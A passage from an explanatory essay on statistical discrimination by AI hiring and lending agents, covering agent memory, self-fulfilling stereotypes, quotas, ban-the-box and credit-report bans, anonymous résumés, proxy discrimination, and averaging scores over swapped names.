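Borrowers shouldn't pay for the experiment through higher rates, which would also raise defaults and distort the evidence. They already bear some of the risk, since 10 to 20 of the 100 will probably default and damage their credit. Smaller loans and longer grace periods would limit the harm. A lender can also learn about people it rejected without lending to them, by checking whether they repaid their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did.

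Hiring someone as a trial may keep another applicant from getting the job. An employer does less harm if it tests applicants with interviews or paid work samples, and if it chooses people just below its usual cutoff, who are nearly as promising as those just above. In triage, a hospital should not make patients wait longer to test its ranking. It can order an extra blood test or a nurse's reassessment for some low-priority patients, at its own expense.

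### What lasting memory changes

In the hiring game, the models kept the results of earlier hires only within a run. If an employer used such an agent to fill 1,000 vacancies and cleared its memory after every 40, the agent might favor Tufas for medical jobs in one run and Wekis in the next, and much of the inequality would average out. If the agent kept its memory throughout, luck in the first few hires could affect who it chose for all the remaining vacancies.

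Lasting memory also gives an agent more opportunities to mistake luck for a pattern. Suppose a lender's agent makes three loans in each of 200 neighborhoods, and the true default rate in every neighborhood is 6%. In about two neighborhoods, at least two of the three borrowers will default by chance. If the agent notes that those areas are risky, it will still have the notes after it has lost the information that each was based on only three loans.

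It would be safer to store "three loans, two defaults" and let ordinary software combine the count with the overall rate. If the lender gives the 6% rate as much weight as 100 earlier loans, two defaults in three raise the neighborhood's estimated default rate only to 7.8%.

An agent's notes about individuals can cause similar trouble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent may infer once that a person probably has a low income and use that guess in every later interaction. The person can ask a lender to correct a wrong credit record, but the agent's guess didn't come from a record, so a correction request may not fix it.

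Such notes need not contain obviously prejudiced language. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) includes stories in which an older worker struggles with a new tool and a younger colleague solves the problem. *Memories That Discriminate*, which tests a hiring agent, points out that safety filters may miss a biased reading of a memory that contains no explicit stereotype.

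Agents that share a memory can also pass on their mistakes. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), an evaluator gave one agent extra credit for long answers or appeals to authority, and a second agent drew on the first one's stored experiences. The bias could carry over to the second agent, depending on the type of bias. The experiment did not involve social groups, but a hiring agent that reads another agent's notes could pick up a bias against a college in the same way.

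More exploration would not prevent all of this. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, agents identified only by number did tasks at which each succeeded 80% of the time, then judged what roles the others were suited to. With the study's four job categories, an index of role stereotyping would be 0.35 if the agents did not stereotype. It averaged about 0.9 when an AI supervisor assigned tasks using past results, and about 0.7 when tasks were assigned at random. Random assignment lets every agent try every kind of task, so selective labels could not have misled the agents in that condition. They still treated a few lucky or unlucky results as evidence of what another agent was suited for.

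## When people respond to how they expect to be judged

In nearly every example so far, an applicant's skill was fixed before the agent opened the file. But people decide whether to train partly based on whether they think training will get them a job. If members of a group expect employers to reject them, fewer will train, and employers who assumed that few of them were qualified will turn out to be right.

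### Two beliefs that both prove correct

Kenneth Arrow described this process in 1973, and Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed it into a full model. Workers first decide whether to pay for training that qualifies them for a better job. The cost varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups. Employers can't see who trained. They see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, and they choose the result they will require from each group. Both sides follow simple rules:

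- A worker trains if the cost is less than the value of the job multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting it.
- An employer hires a worker for the better job if the expected profit from a qualified hire is at least as large as the expected loss from an unqualified one.

Suppose people who have trained pass a test 90% of the time and others pass 30% of the time. The job is worth 1 to a worker, and employers hire someone who passes only if that person is at least 50% likely to be qualified. In each group, 20 of every 100 people can train at no cost and do so whether or not it gets them hired. Another 40 can train at a cost below 0.6, and the other 40 would have to pay more.

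| Share employers expect to be qualified | Chance that someone who passes is qualified | Do employers hire those who pass? | Value of training | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | Yes | 0.6 | 60% |
| 20% | 43% | No | 0 | 20% |

In the first row, 66 of every 100 people pass, and 54 of them are qualified. Employers hire everyone who passes, which makes training worth 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6, and 60 people train. In the second row, 42 people pass but only 18 of them are qualified, so employers hire nobody, and only the people who can train for nothing do. Employers could hold the first belief about group A and the second about group B and be right about both, even though the groups started out identical.

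Small errors don't overturn either belief. Employers hire people who pass as long as they expect at least 25% of the group to be qualified, so an employer who overestimates B's share at 23% still hires nobody from B. A few trial hires can expose an ordinary false belief, but they wouldn't change the belief about B. An agent that hired 100 people from B who had passed would find about 43 of them qualified, just as it expected.

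As Coate and Loury point out, an employer who understands this can't change it alone, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. If the costs of the middle 40 people range evenly from 0 to 0.6, 25% of B would train, and other employers would have reason to follow, only once an eighth of all employers started hiring people from B who pass. If an eighth of employers used one company's screening model, that company could make the change by itself. Its clients would lose money at first, because fewer than half of their new hires from B would be qualified.

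Arrow's own version works through pay. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100, and an employer has to spend 12 to find out whether a worker has the skill. If 60% of a group are skilled, competition raises skilled pay to 80, because testing ten workers costs 120 and the employer recovers that by making 20 on each of the six who are skilled. If only 20% are skilled, skilled pay is 40. When unskilled work pays 30, training raises pay by 50 in the first group and 10 in the second. The first group therefore has more reason to train, which can keep its skilled share higher. Coate and Loury instead assumed equal pay for the same work, because unequal pay is easy to detect, and studied who gets the better job.

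In their model, A loses nothing if B escapes the trap. A can lose if the groups' work is connected. Fang and Moro describe a model by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman (2004) in which more training in one group makes qualified workers less scarce, which lowers the other group's reward for training. One group can then benefit from the other's disadvantage and has a reason to oppose a remedy.

### Noisier tests and less training

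In Coate and Loury's model, the test is equally good for both groups. In Lundberg and Startz's model, one group trains less because its test is noisier. An extra point of skill raises the employer's estimate by w, the weight on the score. If training that adds X points costs c × X²/2, the next point costs c × X, so the worker stops when:

X = w / c

Suppose c is 0.05, and the test has n = 5 for A and n = 10 for B, so w is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. People in A add 16 points of skill and people in B add 10. If both groups would average 34 without training, they end up at 50 and 44, the averages in the first worked example. An employer who measured the groups' skill would find a real difference and might not realize that the test had caused it. A more precise test for B would close the gap without employers first having to change their minds about B.

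Expectations can also affect people who already have the job. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2017), Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente studied cashiers at a French grocery chain who had almost no say in which manager they worked under each day. On days with managers who showed more bias on a psychological test, minority cashiers were absent more often and scanned items more slowly. This did not happen with other cashiers. The biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

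Minority and other cashiers performed about equally on average, but minority cashiers did better than the others under unbiased managers. A scoring model fitted to those records would probably rate the two groups equally, and so underestimate how well minority cashiers could perform under an unbiased manager. The study is about daily effort, though, and doesn't show that people train less because they expect rejection.

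### When an algorithm sets the standard

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend Coate and Loury's model to algorithms that use many features. In each round, an institution chooses the rule that earns it the most, and people then look at how the rule treated their group and decide whether to become qualified. As before, their incentive to qualify depends on the gap between a qualified and an unqualified person's chance of acceptance.

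If one rule can identify every qualified person in every group, the only outcome in which anyone trains is also the best one. Problems arise when the data the algorithm uses to identify qualified people differs between groups. Suppose qualified people in group A score between 50 and 100 on a test and unqualified people score between 0 and 50, while in group B qualified people score between 80 and 100 and unqualified people score between 0 and 80. Scores are spread evenly within those ranges. The groups are the same size, a job is worth 0.5, training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a bad hire costs as much as a good hire earns.

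| Cutoff for everyone | Share of A who train | Share of B who train |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 31% |
| 80 | 20% | 50% |

With a cutoff of 50, the employer judges everyone in A correctly but also accepts three-eighths of B's unqualified applicants, who then have less reason to train. With a cutoff of 80, it rejects 60% of A's qualified applicants, so fewer people in A train. Either cutoff is the most profitable once people have adjusted to it, so an employer that keeps refitting its model will stay with whichever it reaches first. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a setting where neither group was at an inherent disadvantage. Each stable outcome favored one group, and the balanced outcome was unstable.

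Incentives also matter in the dispute over error rates. In the earlier example with one test on file and a bar of 55, increasing true skill from 50 to 60 raised a group A applicant's chance of being hired by 34 percentage points, but a group B applicant's by only 22. Patty and Penn point out that equal error rates give both groups the same incentives. They cite a model by Jung and colleagues (2020) in which the rule that best deters crime usually has equal error rates.

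### Whether applicants can learn the rule

People can respond to a rule only if they have some idea what it is. Applicants may know that a law firm rarely hires from their college, but they seldom know which model reads their application or what its instructions are. Even the employer may not know how the model will assess a particular application.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested how much a résumé's presentation affects the scores it gets from six small open models. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five ways, including versions that were wordier, written in paragraphs, polished by AI, or jumbled as file conversion can leave them. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared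 candidates' scores in pairs.

Changing only the presentation altered the result of between 29% and 46% of the comparisons, sometimes correcting a mistake. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score 78% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so 64% of the time. If two people compete for one job and the higher score wins, with no ties, being the stronger candidate raises the chance of getting the job from 22% to 78% with Llama, but only from 36% to 64% with Mistral. The workers Lundberg and Startz describe would therefore train less if Mistral scored them. The models in this experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger current models may be more consistent.

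An unpredictable agent probably weakens everyone's incentive to train. Applicants who hear that an agent rejects people like them may also be discouraged, even if what they hear is false, because they act on what they expect the agent to do.

### Improving the skill or only the application

Applicants can also respond by appearing more qualified without becoming so. If a writing tool lets unqualified people in the two-outcome example pass 70% of the time instead of 30%, training is worth 0.2 instead of 0.6. If training costs for the middle 40 people are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, the share of the whole group who train falls from 60% to 33%. Someone who passes is then only 39% likely to be qualified, so employers stop hiring. The share who train falls to 20%, and the good outcome is no longer possible for either group.

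Something like the first step may have happened on Freelancer.com, a website for freelance work. A study by Galdin and Silbert, cited in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), found that widespread use of AI made written applications less informative and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often.

A screening model may also favor applicants who use the same model to write their résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés written by people before AI writing tools became common. The researchers had language models write new versions of the opening summary, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original. After they adjusted for measures of writing quality, GPT-4o chose its own version about 91% of the time. Most of the other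 large models did so at least 83% of the time, and the smallest model showed no preference. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own summaries.

These models are now old and were given only the summaries. Pagan and colleagues tested newer models on complete applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. The choice of writing model changed the average score by up to about one point when the evaluators were given only the letter, but this effect shrank sharply when they were also given the CV.

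The choice of writing tool still hurt some candidates. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a laptop for free, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The difference in tools pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the two whom random variation in the scores would have displaced anyway. The candidates could not have known that the tool was the reason. If people in one group can less often afford the better tools, their letters become a biased signal, even though the screening model is not told which group they belong to.

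Employers can weaken a model's preference for its own writing. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, which cut Llama 3.3 70B's preference a great deal but GPT-4o's only modestly. They also had each large model vote alongside two small ones with little preference for their own writing. For GPT-4o, the gap between how often its own version and the human one were chosen fell from 82 to 30 percentage points. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would still have cut the gap to 41 points, while making the panel worse at spotting good candidates, so an employer should check that such a panel still picks better applicants before relying on it. Employers could remove the cover letter's influence more directly by asking for a supervised work sample or giving the agent only the CV.

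### When a quota raises skill and when it lowers it

Coate and Loury studied a quota that requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. If employers' beliefs about group B keep its members from training, the quota might make training worthwhile, change those beliefs and then become unnecessary.

Suppose that A supplies four times as many applicants as B in the two-outcome example. Employers hire 66 of every 100 people from A, all of whom passed. Only 42 of every 100 from B pass, so to match that rate, employers also have to hire 24 of the 58 who failed. To avoid hiring those 24, they would have to turn away 96 people from A who passed.

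Someone from B who trains now has a 94% chance of getting the job, compared with 59% for someone who doesn't. Training is therefore worth 0.35, more than before the quota but less than if employers hired only those who passed. What happens next depends on how much training costs the middle 40 people. If their costs range evenly from 0 to 0.6, 23 of them train. More people from B then pass, so employers hire fewer who failed, training becomes more valuable, and the qualified share of B climbs toward 60%. If training instead costs each of them 0.5, none of them trains. Employers still believe, correctly, that only 20% of B are qualified, and they keep hiring people who failed the test.

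Economists call this second result a patronizing equilibrium. It can leave a group less qualified than it was before the quota. Fang and Moro illustrate this with Coate and Loury's example of a test that people can pass, fail or get an unclear result on. Qualified people pass 40% of the time, unqualified people fail 80% of the time, and the rest of the results are unclear. The job is worth 1 to a worker, and training costs range evenly from 0 to 1. An employer loses four times as much on a bad hire as it earns on a good one, and A makes up 90% of applicants. Without a quota, employers can hire everyone from A who doesn't fail and only those from B who pass, in which case 80% of A and 40% of B train. With the quota, employers start by hiring two-thirds of the people from B who fail. This makes training less valuable, so the qualified share of B falls until it reaches 20%, when employers are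 hiring three-quarters of those who fail.

Coate and Loury's rough rule is that a quota is sure to work if either the test reveals little about who has trained, or training is a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest incentives hiring could provide. Many jobs meet neither condition.

The size of the quota matters too. If the first target in the two-outcome example is to hire 42 of every 100 people from B, employers can meet it with people who passed. Training is then worth the full 0.6, and 60% of B train even if it costs 0.5. After that, 66 of every 100 pass, and the target can rise to 66 without employers hiring anyone who failed. Raising targets gradually might be more likely to work than demanding equal shares at once. Fang and Moro report that Coate and Loury reached a similar conclusion in a second paper, in which employers were also prejudiced. An AI agent would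 make gradual increases easier to manage, because its operator can count how many people from each group pass and block recommendations of people who failed.

Quotas can also hurt the group they are meant to help when competition sets wages. In a 2003 model by Moro and Norman that Fang and Moro review, employers under a quota have to pay some workers in that group less than those workers produce. The group can end up worse off unless the quota also leads many more of its members to train.

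Coate and Loury's model doesn't predict how often a patronizing equilibrium would occur. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the model in a laboratory and easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, in which the quota eliminates the stereotype. When the theory predicted a patronizing equilibrium, participants didn't behave as predicted. This is mildly encouraging, but a laboratory game can't show how people would decide whether to undertake years of training.

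### Separate standards for each group

In the example where A's dividing line is 50 and B's is 80, the employer could solve the problem by using a separate cutoff for each group, where the law allows it. The employer would then judge everyone correctly, and 50% of each group would train. Liu and colleagues prove that separate rules never reduce a group's training when a perfect rule exists for each group.

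With imperfect signals, using a separate rule for each group can preserve the trap. In the two-outcome example, employers judge B separately, so they refuse even the people from B who pass. If the groups were equal in size and employers had to use one rule for both, two-thirds of those who passed would be qualified. Employers would then hire everyone who passed, and people from B would start to train.

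Liu and colleagues also simulated lending using the distributions of about 300,000 real credit scores. They assumed that people could invest in becoming able to repay, which they admit is unrealistic. When the costs of investing were spread evenly over a range, separate rules for each group raised the share of White and Asian people who invested and lowered the share of Black and Hispanic people who did, all by less than 3 percentage points. With other cost distributions, the effect was much larger and depended on how many people in a group could repay at the start.

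Coate and Loury thought a requirement to treat equal test results equally would work but would be hard to enforce, because an outsider can't see everything an employer knows about a worker. With an AI agent, an auditor can come closer to having the same information as the decision-maker by running a correspondence audit on the actual file, if the operator has kept the file and the prompt. However, proxies in the file may still reveal the group.

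A lower standard for one group can also do more harm in lending than in hiring. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A lender that wants to approve more people from a disadvantaged group accepts 100 applicants who each have a 60% chance of repaying. Sixty of them gain 75 points and forty lose 150, so the average score falls by 15 points and the group looks riskier to the next lender. The loans would raise the average only if borrowers had more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 paper showing that fairness rules based only on today's decisions can miss such delayed effects.

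### Paying for training

Coate and Loury conclude that rewarding workers directly for advancing ends a stereotype more reliably than pressing employers to promote them. In the two-outcome example, a bonus for getting the better job would achieve nothing at first, because employers hire nobody from B, but paying for training would work. Employers need to expect 25% of B to train and only 20% do, so training five more people in every 100 would be enough. If costs range evenly from 0 to 0.6, training the cheapest five would cost less than 0.2 in total, or a fifth of the value of one job. The payments could stop once employers were hiring from B.

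But employers who hire nobody from B wouldn't see the change, so whoever pays for the training should also publish evidence of it, such as how many people who passed the test had trained. An AI agent would need that evidence too, and might not weigh it correctly.

In Liu and colleagues' analysis, lower training costs make a better outcome possible for a group even when the algorithm judges its members poorly, though the group may not reach it. In the lending simulation, subsidies for Black borrowers generally increased the share who could repay. Very large subsidies reduced that share in other groups. In the subsidized group, they started a cycle in which the lender kept changing its standard and people kept adjusting. Moderate subsidies therefore seem safer than very large ones.

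The money should also go toward improving skill rather than the appearance of skill. Liu and colleagues cite work by Hu and others (2019) in which helping a disadvantaged group raise its test scores, without improving what the test measures, could harm the group. A free subscription to a writing tool might have the same problem, although it would at least stop applicants from losing out because they couldn't afford one.

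### After the policy ends

A temporary policy can be enough if it moves a group from one stable outcome to another. In a model by Hu and Chen (2018) that Liu and colleagues describe, employers must hire equal shares of each group only in a temporary labor market. The rule gives workers a chance to build good reputations, which lead to equal outcomes in the permanent market, where the rule doesn't apply.

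Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) studies the affirmative-action rules that US employers must follow if they sell to the federal government. Miller compared workplaces as they came under the rules and as they left. Five years after a workplace came under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by about 0.8 percentage points on average, and it kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller suggests that employers responded partly by improving how they screened applicants, and then kept the better methods. The study doesn't show whether more people trained, so it supports temporary policies more strongly than Coate and Loury's account of how they work.

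Both accounts depend on employers learning something and retaining it. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn from the people an employer hires while a quota is in force. If the quota works and the qualified share of B rises from 20% to 60%, the agent may still judge B by what it learned from old text. It would then start rejecting people from B again when the quota ends, and they would have less reason to train. Before lifting the quota, the employer could fit a scoring model to the results of its recent hires, use that model to set the hiring standard, and check that the new system still hires people from B who pass.

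## Hiding the group and its proxies from the decision-maker

A quota works only if the employer knows who belongs to which group. Other policies try to keep employers and lenders from knowing. Some hide the group label, for example by removing names from résumés. Others hide an individual signal that tends to look worse in one group, such as a criminal record or a credit report.

In Phelps's formula, hiding the group label has a different effect from hiding a signal about the applicant. Without the label, an employer has to use one overall average for everyone. An employer who can't see a signal knows less about each applicant, so w falls and the average counts for more. If a policy hides the signal but leaves the label visible, statistical discrimination can increase.

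### Criminal records

"Ban the box" laws stop US employers from asking about criminal convictions on the application form, where applicants usually tick a box. Employers can still ask later. Supporters hoped the laws would particularly help Black men, who are more likely to have a conviction.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's ban-the-box law took effect. Each applicant had a distinctively Black or white name, and the researchers randomly varied whether he had a felony conviction. They used employers that had never asked about convictions to account for other changes over the same period.

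Employers that asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call an applicant without one than an applicant with one. Before the ban-the-box laws, these employers called white applicants 7% more often than similar Black applicants. After they removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. An earlier version of the paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), found some evidence that Black applicants without a conviction lost callbacks and white applicants with one gained them.

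Accurate guesses about convictions would probably have produced a much smaller gap. The 2016 version cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans. If an employer that couldn't see convictions used those figures to estimate how many applicants in each group had one, and called each group at the average rate for that mix, it would call white applicants about 8% more often than Black applicants. Adding the earlier 7% gap brings the total to about 16%. To reach 43%, the employer would have to act as though roughly 70% of Black applicants had a conviction. The calculation is rough, because young men applying for entry-level jobs differ from the whole population, but it fits Agan and Starr's view that employers overestimated the difference.

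A callback is only a step toward a job, and the evidence on employment is mixed. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted the laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced employment among young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), corrected errors in how that study had recorded the laws. The estimate from one national survey hardly changed. But a second survey no longer showed a detectable effect, even though its much larger sample should have made an effect of that size easier to find.

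Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, followed the smaller survey up to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers. Among young Black men without a four-year degree, the laws were associated with a 3 to 4 point fall in employment up to 2014 and a 2 point rise afterwards. They found no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang doubt that such laws could have had so large an effect.

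The laws may also do little for people with convictions. Rose found that in Seattle, where the law covered private employers too, people with criminal records were no more likely to get jobs after it took effect than similar people elsewhere. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area in which 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016.

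Agan and Starr's experiment remains the better evidence on how employers react when they can't see applicants' criminal records, since it compared the same employers before and after they removed the question from their applications. It is unclear from the employment studies whether that reaction reduced Black men's employment much overall.

Deleting convictions from the files a hiring agent reads could cause the same reaction. The operator can check for this beforehand by running the agent on a set of files with and without the conviction field, swapping the names in both versions. If swapping names changes the agent's decisions more when the field is missing, the agent is probably using names to guess at convictions.

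### Credit reports

Several US states have banned employers from using applicants' credit reports. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that these bans reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. Black workers who were hired became 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily.

Bartik and Nelson attribute both results to the signals employers still had. The noise in interviews and other screening tools had a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. They argue more generally that removing a signal harms the groups for whom it was most precise relative to the alternatives, even if those groups have worse results on it.

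Suppose that groups A and B both have an average skill of 50 with s = 10, and that an interview has n = 10 for A and n = 16 for B. A credit report is as informative as a test with n = 10 for both groups. If the bar is 65, an employer with both signals passes 3.3% of A and 2.5% of B. Without the credit report, it passes 1.7% of A and only 0.2% of B. If the groups are equal in size and the employer has the same number of jobs to fill, it has to lower the bar to about 62. It then passes 4.6% of A and 1.2% of B, so half of the successful applicants from B lose their places to people from A. (In this example the groups do equally well on the credit report. If B did worse on average for reasons unrelated to skill, and the employer didn't adjust for that, the ban would also remove a bias against B.)

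Shoag (2016) reports in *No More Credit Score* that the bans raised employment among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores. But employers also began to ask for more education and experience in job advertisements, and on balance Black workers and people under 22 did relatively worse.

Before removing a field from an AI agent's files, an operator should check what evidence the agent will use instead. If that evidence is a recorded interview that a model scores less reliably for people with some accents, removing a credit report could do more harm than leaving it in.

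### Names and addresses on résumés

Anonymous résumés produced a similar result in France, even though they hide the group label and leave most of the individual evidence in place.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated an experiment by the French public employment service. Firms could choose whether to take part. The service then randomly assigned their job postings to receive either ordinary résumés or résumés without the name, sex, age, address and marital status. Minority candidates were immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighborhoods, according to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a summary by the research center J-PAL. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below the rate for other candidates with ordinary résumés and 13.1 points below it with anonymous ones.

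Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. First, firms that volunteer for such a program are probably not the ones that discriminate most, and some may have been favoring minority candidates until anonymity prevented it. Second, anonymity stopped recruiters from making allowances for a candidate's circumstances. A recruiter may hold a two-year employment gap against a candidate less if the address is in a district with few jobs, but an anonymous application hides the address.

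The formula similarly gives less weight to scores from a group with noisier records, so a low score counts less against an applicant from that group. An employer who could not see the group would have to treat equal scores alike. Weak applicants from the group with noisier records would then lose most of that advantage, while strong applicants from that group would gain because their high scores would count for more.

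The French result doesn't show what would happen if a law required every employer to use anonymous résumés, including those who currently reject minority candidates because of their names. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* points out that such a law may only delay discrimination, because employers eventually meet the people they interview. This is less of a problem if an AI agent also conducts the interview in writing, but the agent would then read whatever candidates reveal in their answers.

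### Deleting the label from a scoring model

A recruiter who receives an anonymous résumé has to guess the applicant's group, but fitting a scoring model has a comparable effect without any guess.

Suppose borrowers miss an average of 2x + 4g payments, where x is 1 for people who live in a certain neighborhood and 0 for everyone else, and g is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The groups are equal in size, and 80% of B and 20% of A live in the neighborhood. With enough past loans, a lender that uses both x and g will recover the weights of 2 and 4.

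If the lender deletes g and fits the model again, the weight on x has to do the work of both. Of the people in the neighborhood, 80% belong to B, compared with 20% of people elsewhere, so the new weight is:

2 + 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.4

The model now predicts 5.2 missed payments for residents of the neighborhood and 0.8 for everyone else. More than half of that difference comes from who lives there rather than from what the neighborhood itself predicts. Someone from A who lives in the neighborhood misses two payments on average, but the lender treats them as if they would miss more than five.

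Lawyers call it proxy discrimination when a neutral-looking trait stands in for a prohibited one. It can happen without intent, because a model fitted for accuracy will use any available data that improves its predictions. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, expect it to become a bigger challenge for anti-discrimination law as AI improves and firms collect more data.

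Deleting the group g changes the weight on x less when g adds little to what the other fields already predict. If the true weight on g were 0.1 instead of 4, deleting it would raise the weight on x only from 2 to 2.06. The US online lender that Coots and colleagues studied seems to have been closer to that case overall, since adding race and gender barely improved its predictions, although some borrowers' rates changed noticeably.

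### Holding the label at its average

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to keep a useful field without letting it act as a proxy. The lender fits the model with g included, so x gets its own weight of 2. To make predictions, the lender then replaces each applicant's g with the average value, which is 0.5 here. The prediction becomes 2x + 2.

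The table compares this with deleting g alone and with deleting both fields. (The errors leave out the chance variation that no model could predict.)

| Borrower | Share of all borrowers | Average missed payments | Prediction without g | Prediction with g held at 0.5 | Prediction without x or g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, in the neighborhood | 40% | 6 | 5.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Group B, elsewhere | 10% | 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
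| Group A, in the neighborhood | 10% | 2 | 5.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Group A, elsewhere | 40% | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | | 0 | 2.56 | 4 | 7.4 |

Pope and Sydnor's method is less accurate than deleting g alone, because the proxy improved predictions on average. It is much more accurate than also banning the neighborhood field, the comparison they emphasize. The gap between the two groups' average predictions is 2.64 payments when the lender deletes g and 1.2 with their method. The remaining 1.2 arises because more people from B live in a neighborhood that itself predicts missed payments. Someone who accepts Hellman's argument about compounding injustice might object to that remaining gap too.

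The method can also change which applicant looks riskier. Suppose a recent missed rent payment adds 3 to the prediction and is unrelated to both neighborhood and group. Compare an applicant who lives in the neighborhood and paid the rent with an otherwise identical applicant who lives elsewhere and missed a payment. If the lender deletes g, living in the neighborhood adds 4.4, so the first applicant looks riskier. Pope and Sydnor's method reduces that 4.4 to 2, so the second applicant does.

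This method has an advantage when the outcome data are biased. In an earlier example, supervisors rated group B's work 6 points too low. A model that includes the group label would assign those 6 points to the label, and holding the label at its average would then lower everyone's estimate by 3 points. Applicants with equal scores would get equal estimates. The lender or employer does not need to know whether the group difference is real or comes from biased ratings, because the method removes it either way. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep any real difference, for example when screening patients for a disease.

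The correction depends on accurate group data, but US lenders often have to infer each borrower's group. In the missed-payments example, if the inferred label is wrong for a random 10% of borrowers, including it lowers the weight on x from 4.4 to about 3.1, still well above 2. The method also assumes that each field means the same thing in both groups. If credit histories are noisier for group B, setting everyone's group to the average does not correct for that.

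### Rules about what a model may use

The legal objection to Pope and Sydnor's method is that it uses the protected attribute at all. A lender has to collect borrowers' race and put it into the model, where it affects the weights. US law tends to restrict this even when the statistics are accurate. Agan and Starr cite *Manhart*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court held that an employer could not base the terms of a pension plan on the correct prediction that women live longer.

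A defender of the method can answer that the employer in that case treated a woman differently from a man in the same position. Under Pope and Sydnor's method, two applicants who differ only in group get the same prediction. The method uses group data to remove the influence race would otherwise have through the neighborhood. This seems the better reading of the method, but it doesn't settle whether a court would accept it.

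The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that fair-lending law is wrong to focus on which inputs a lender uses. When a flexible model has many correlated fields, race can still affect its output even if race is left out, and including race would sometimes reduce the disparity. Gillis wants regulators to examine the prices a model produces. In the missed-payments example, a rule against using g would allow the model with a weight of 4.4 and prohibit the one with a weight of 2.

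Prince and Schwarcz suggest prohibiting firms from discriminating on any trait that regulators have not approved. Another of their remedies is to make firms collect and disclose data on the protected groups their decisions affect. They also suggest requiring statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables, as Pope and Sydnor's method does. A list of approved inputs would be easiest to enforce, but it would still let in a proxy if it included the neighborhood. It would also be hard to apply to an agent that reads a cover letter, because the inputs are whatever the applicant chose to write.

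### Removing names from what an agent reads

A language model has no coefficient on race, so an operator can't hold race at its average. The closest an operator can come to deleting g is to remove names, pronouns and titles from the file.

Nobody refits the language model after the name is removed, so the removal does not raise its weight on the address the way it does for a scoring model. But the model's training text seldom separates what a neighborhood predicts from who lives there, so its weight on the address is probably closer to 4.4 than to 2 even before the name is removed.

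Redaction also leaves proxies for the group in place. *Before a Human Reads the Name* found that where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect on estimated salaries, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap between men and women. Removing them would have left the part of the gap that came from descriptive wording. The models that Wu and Xiao tested relied on useless group-linked fields even though their input included no group label.

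An operator could also have another model rewrite each application in neutral language. That would remove some cues, but it would also remove evidence of how well the applicant writes, and the rewriting model could introduce errors. Removing colleges and addresses, like removing the neighborhood from the scoring model, can discard information about the person.

### Averaging over swapped names

An operator can also run each file several times with names from different groups and average the results, instead of removing the name. Suppose an agent scores an application at 70 with a white man's name, 74 with a Black woman's name, and 72 with each of two other names. The applicant gets 72 whatever their real name is. If every file is run with the same set of names, an applicant's real name cannot affect the average, apart from random variation between runs. This follows from arithmetic, so it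 holds for any prompt or model.

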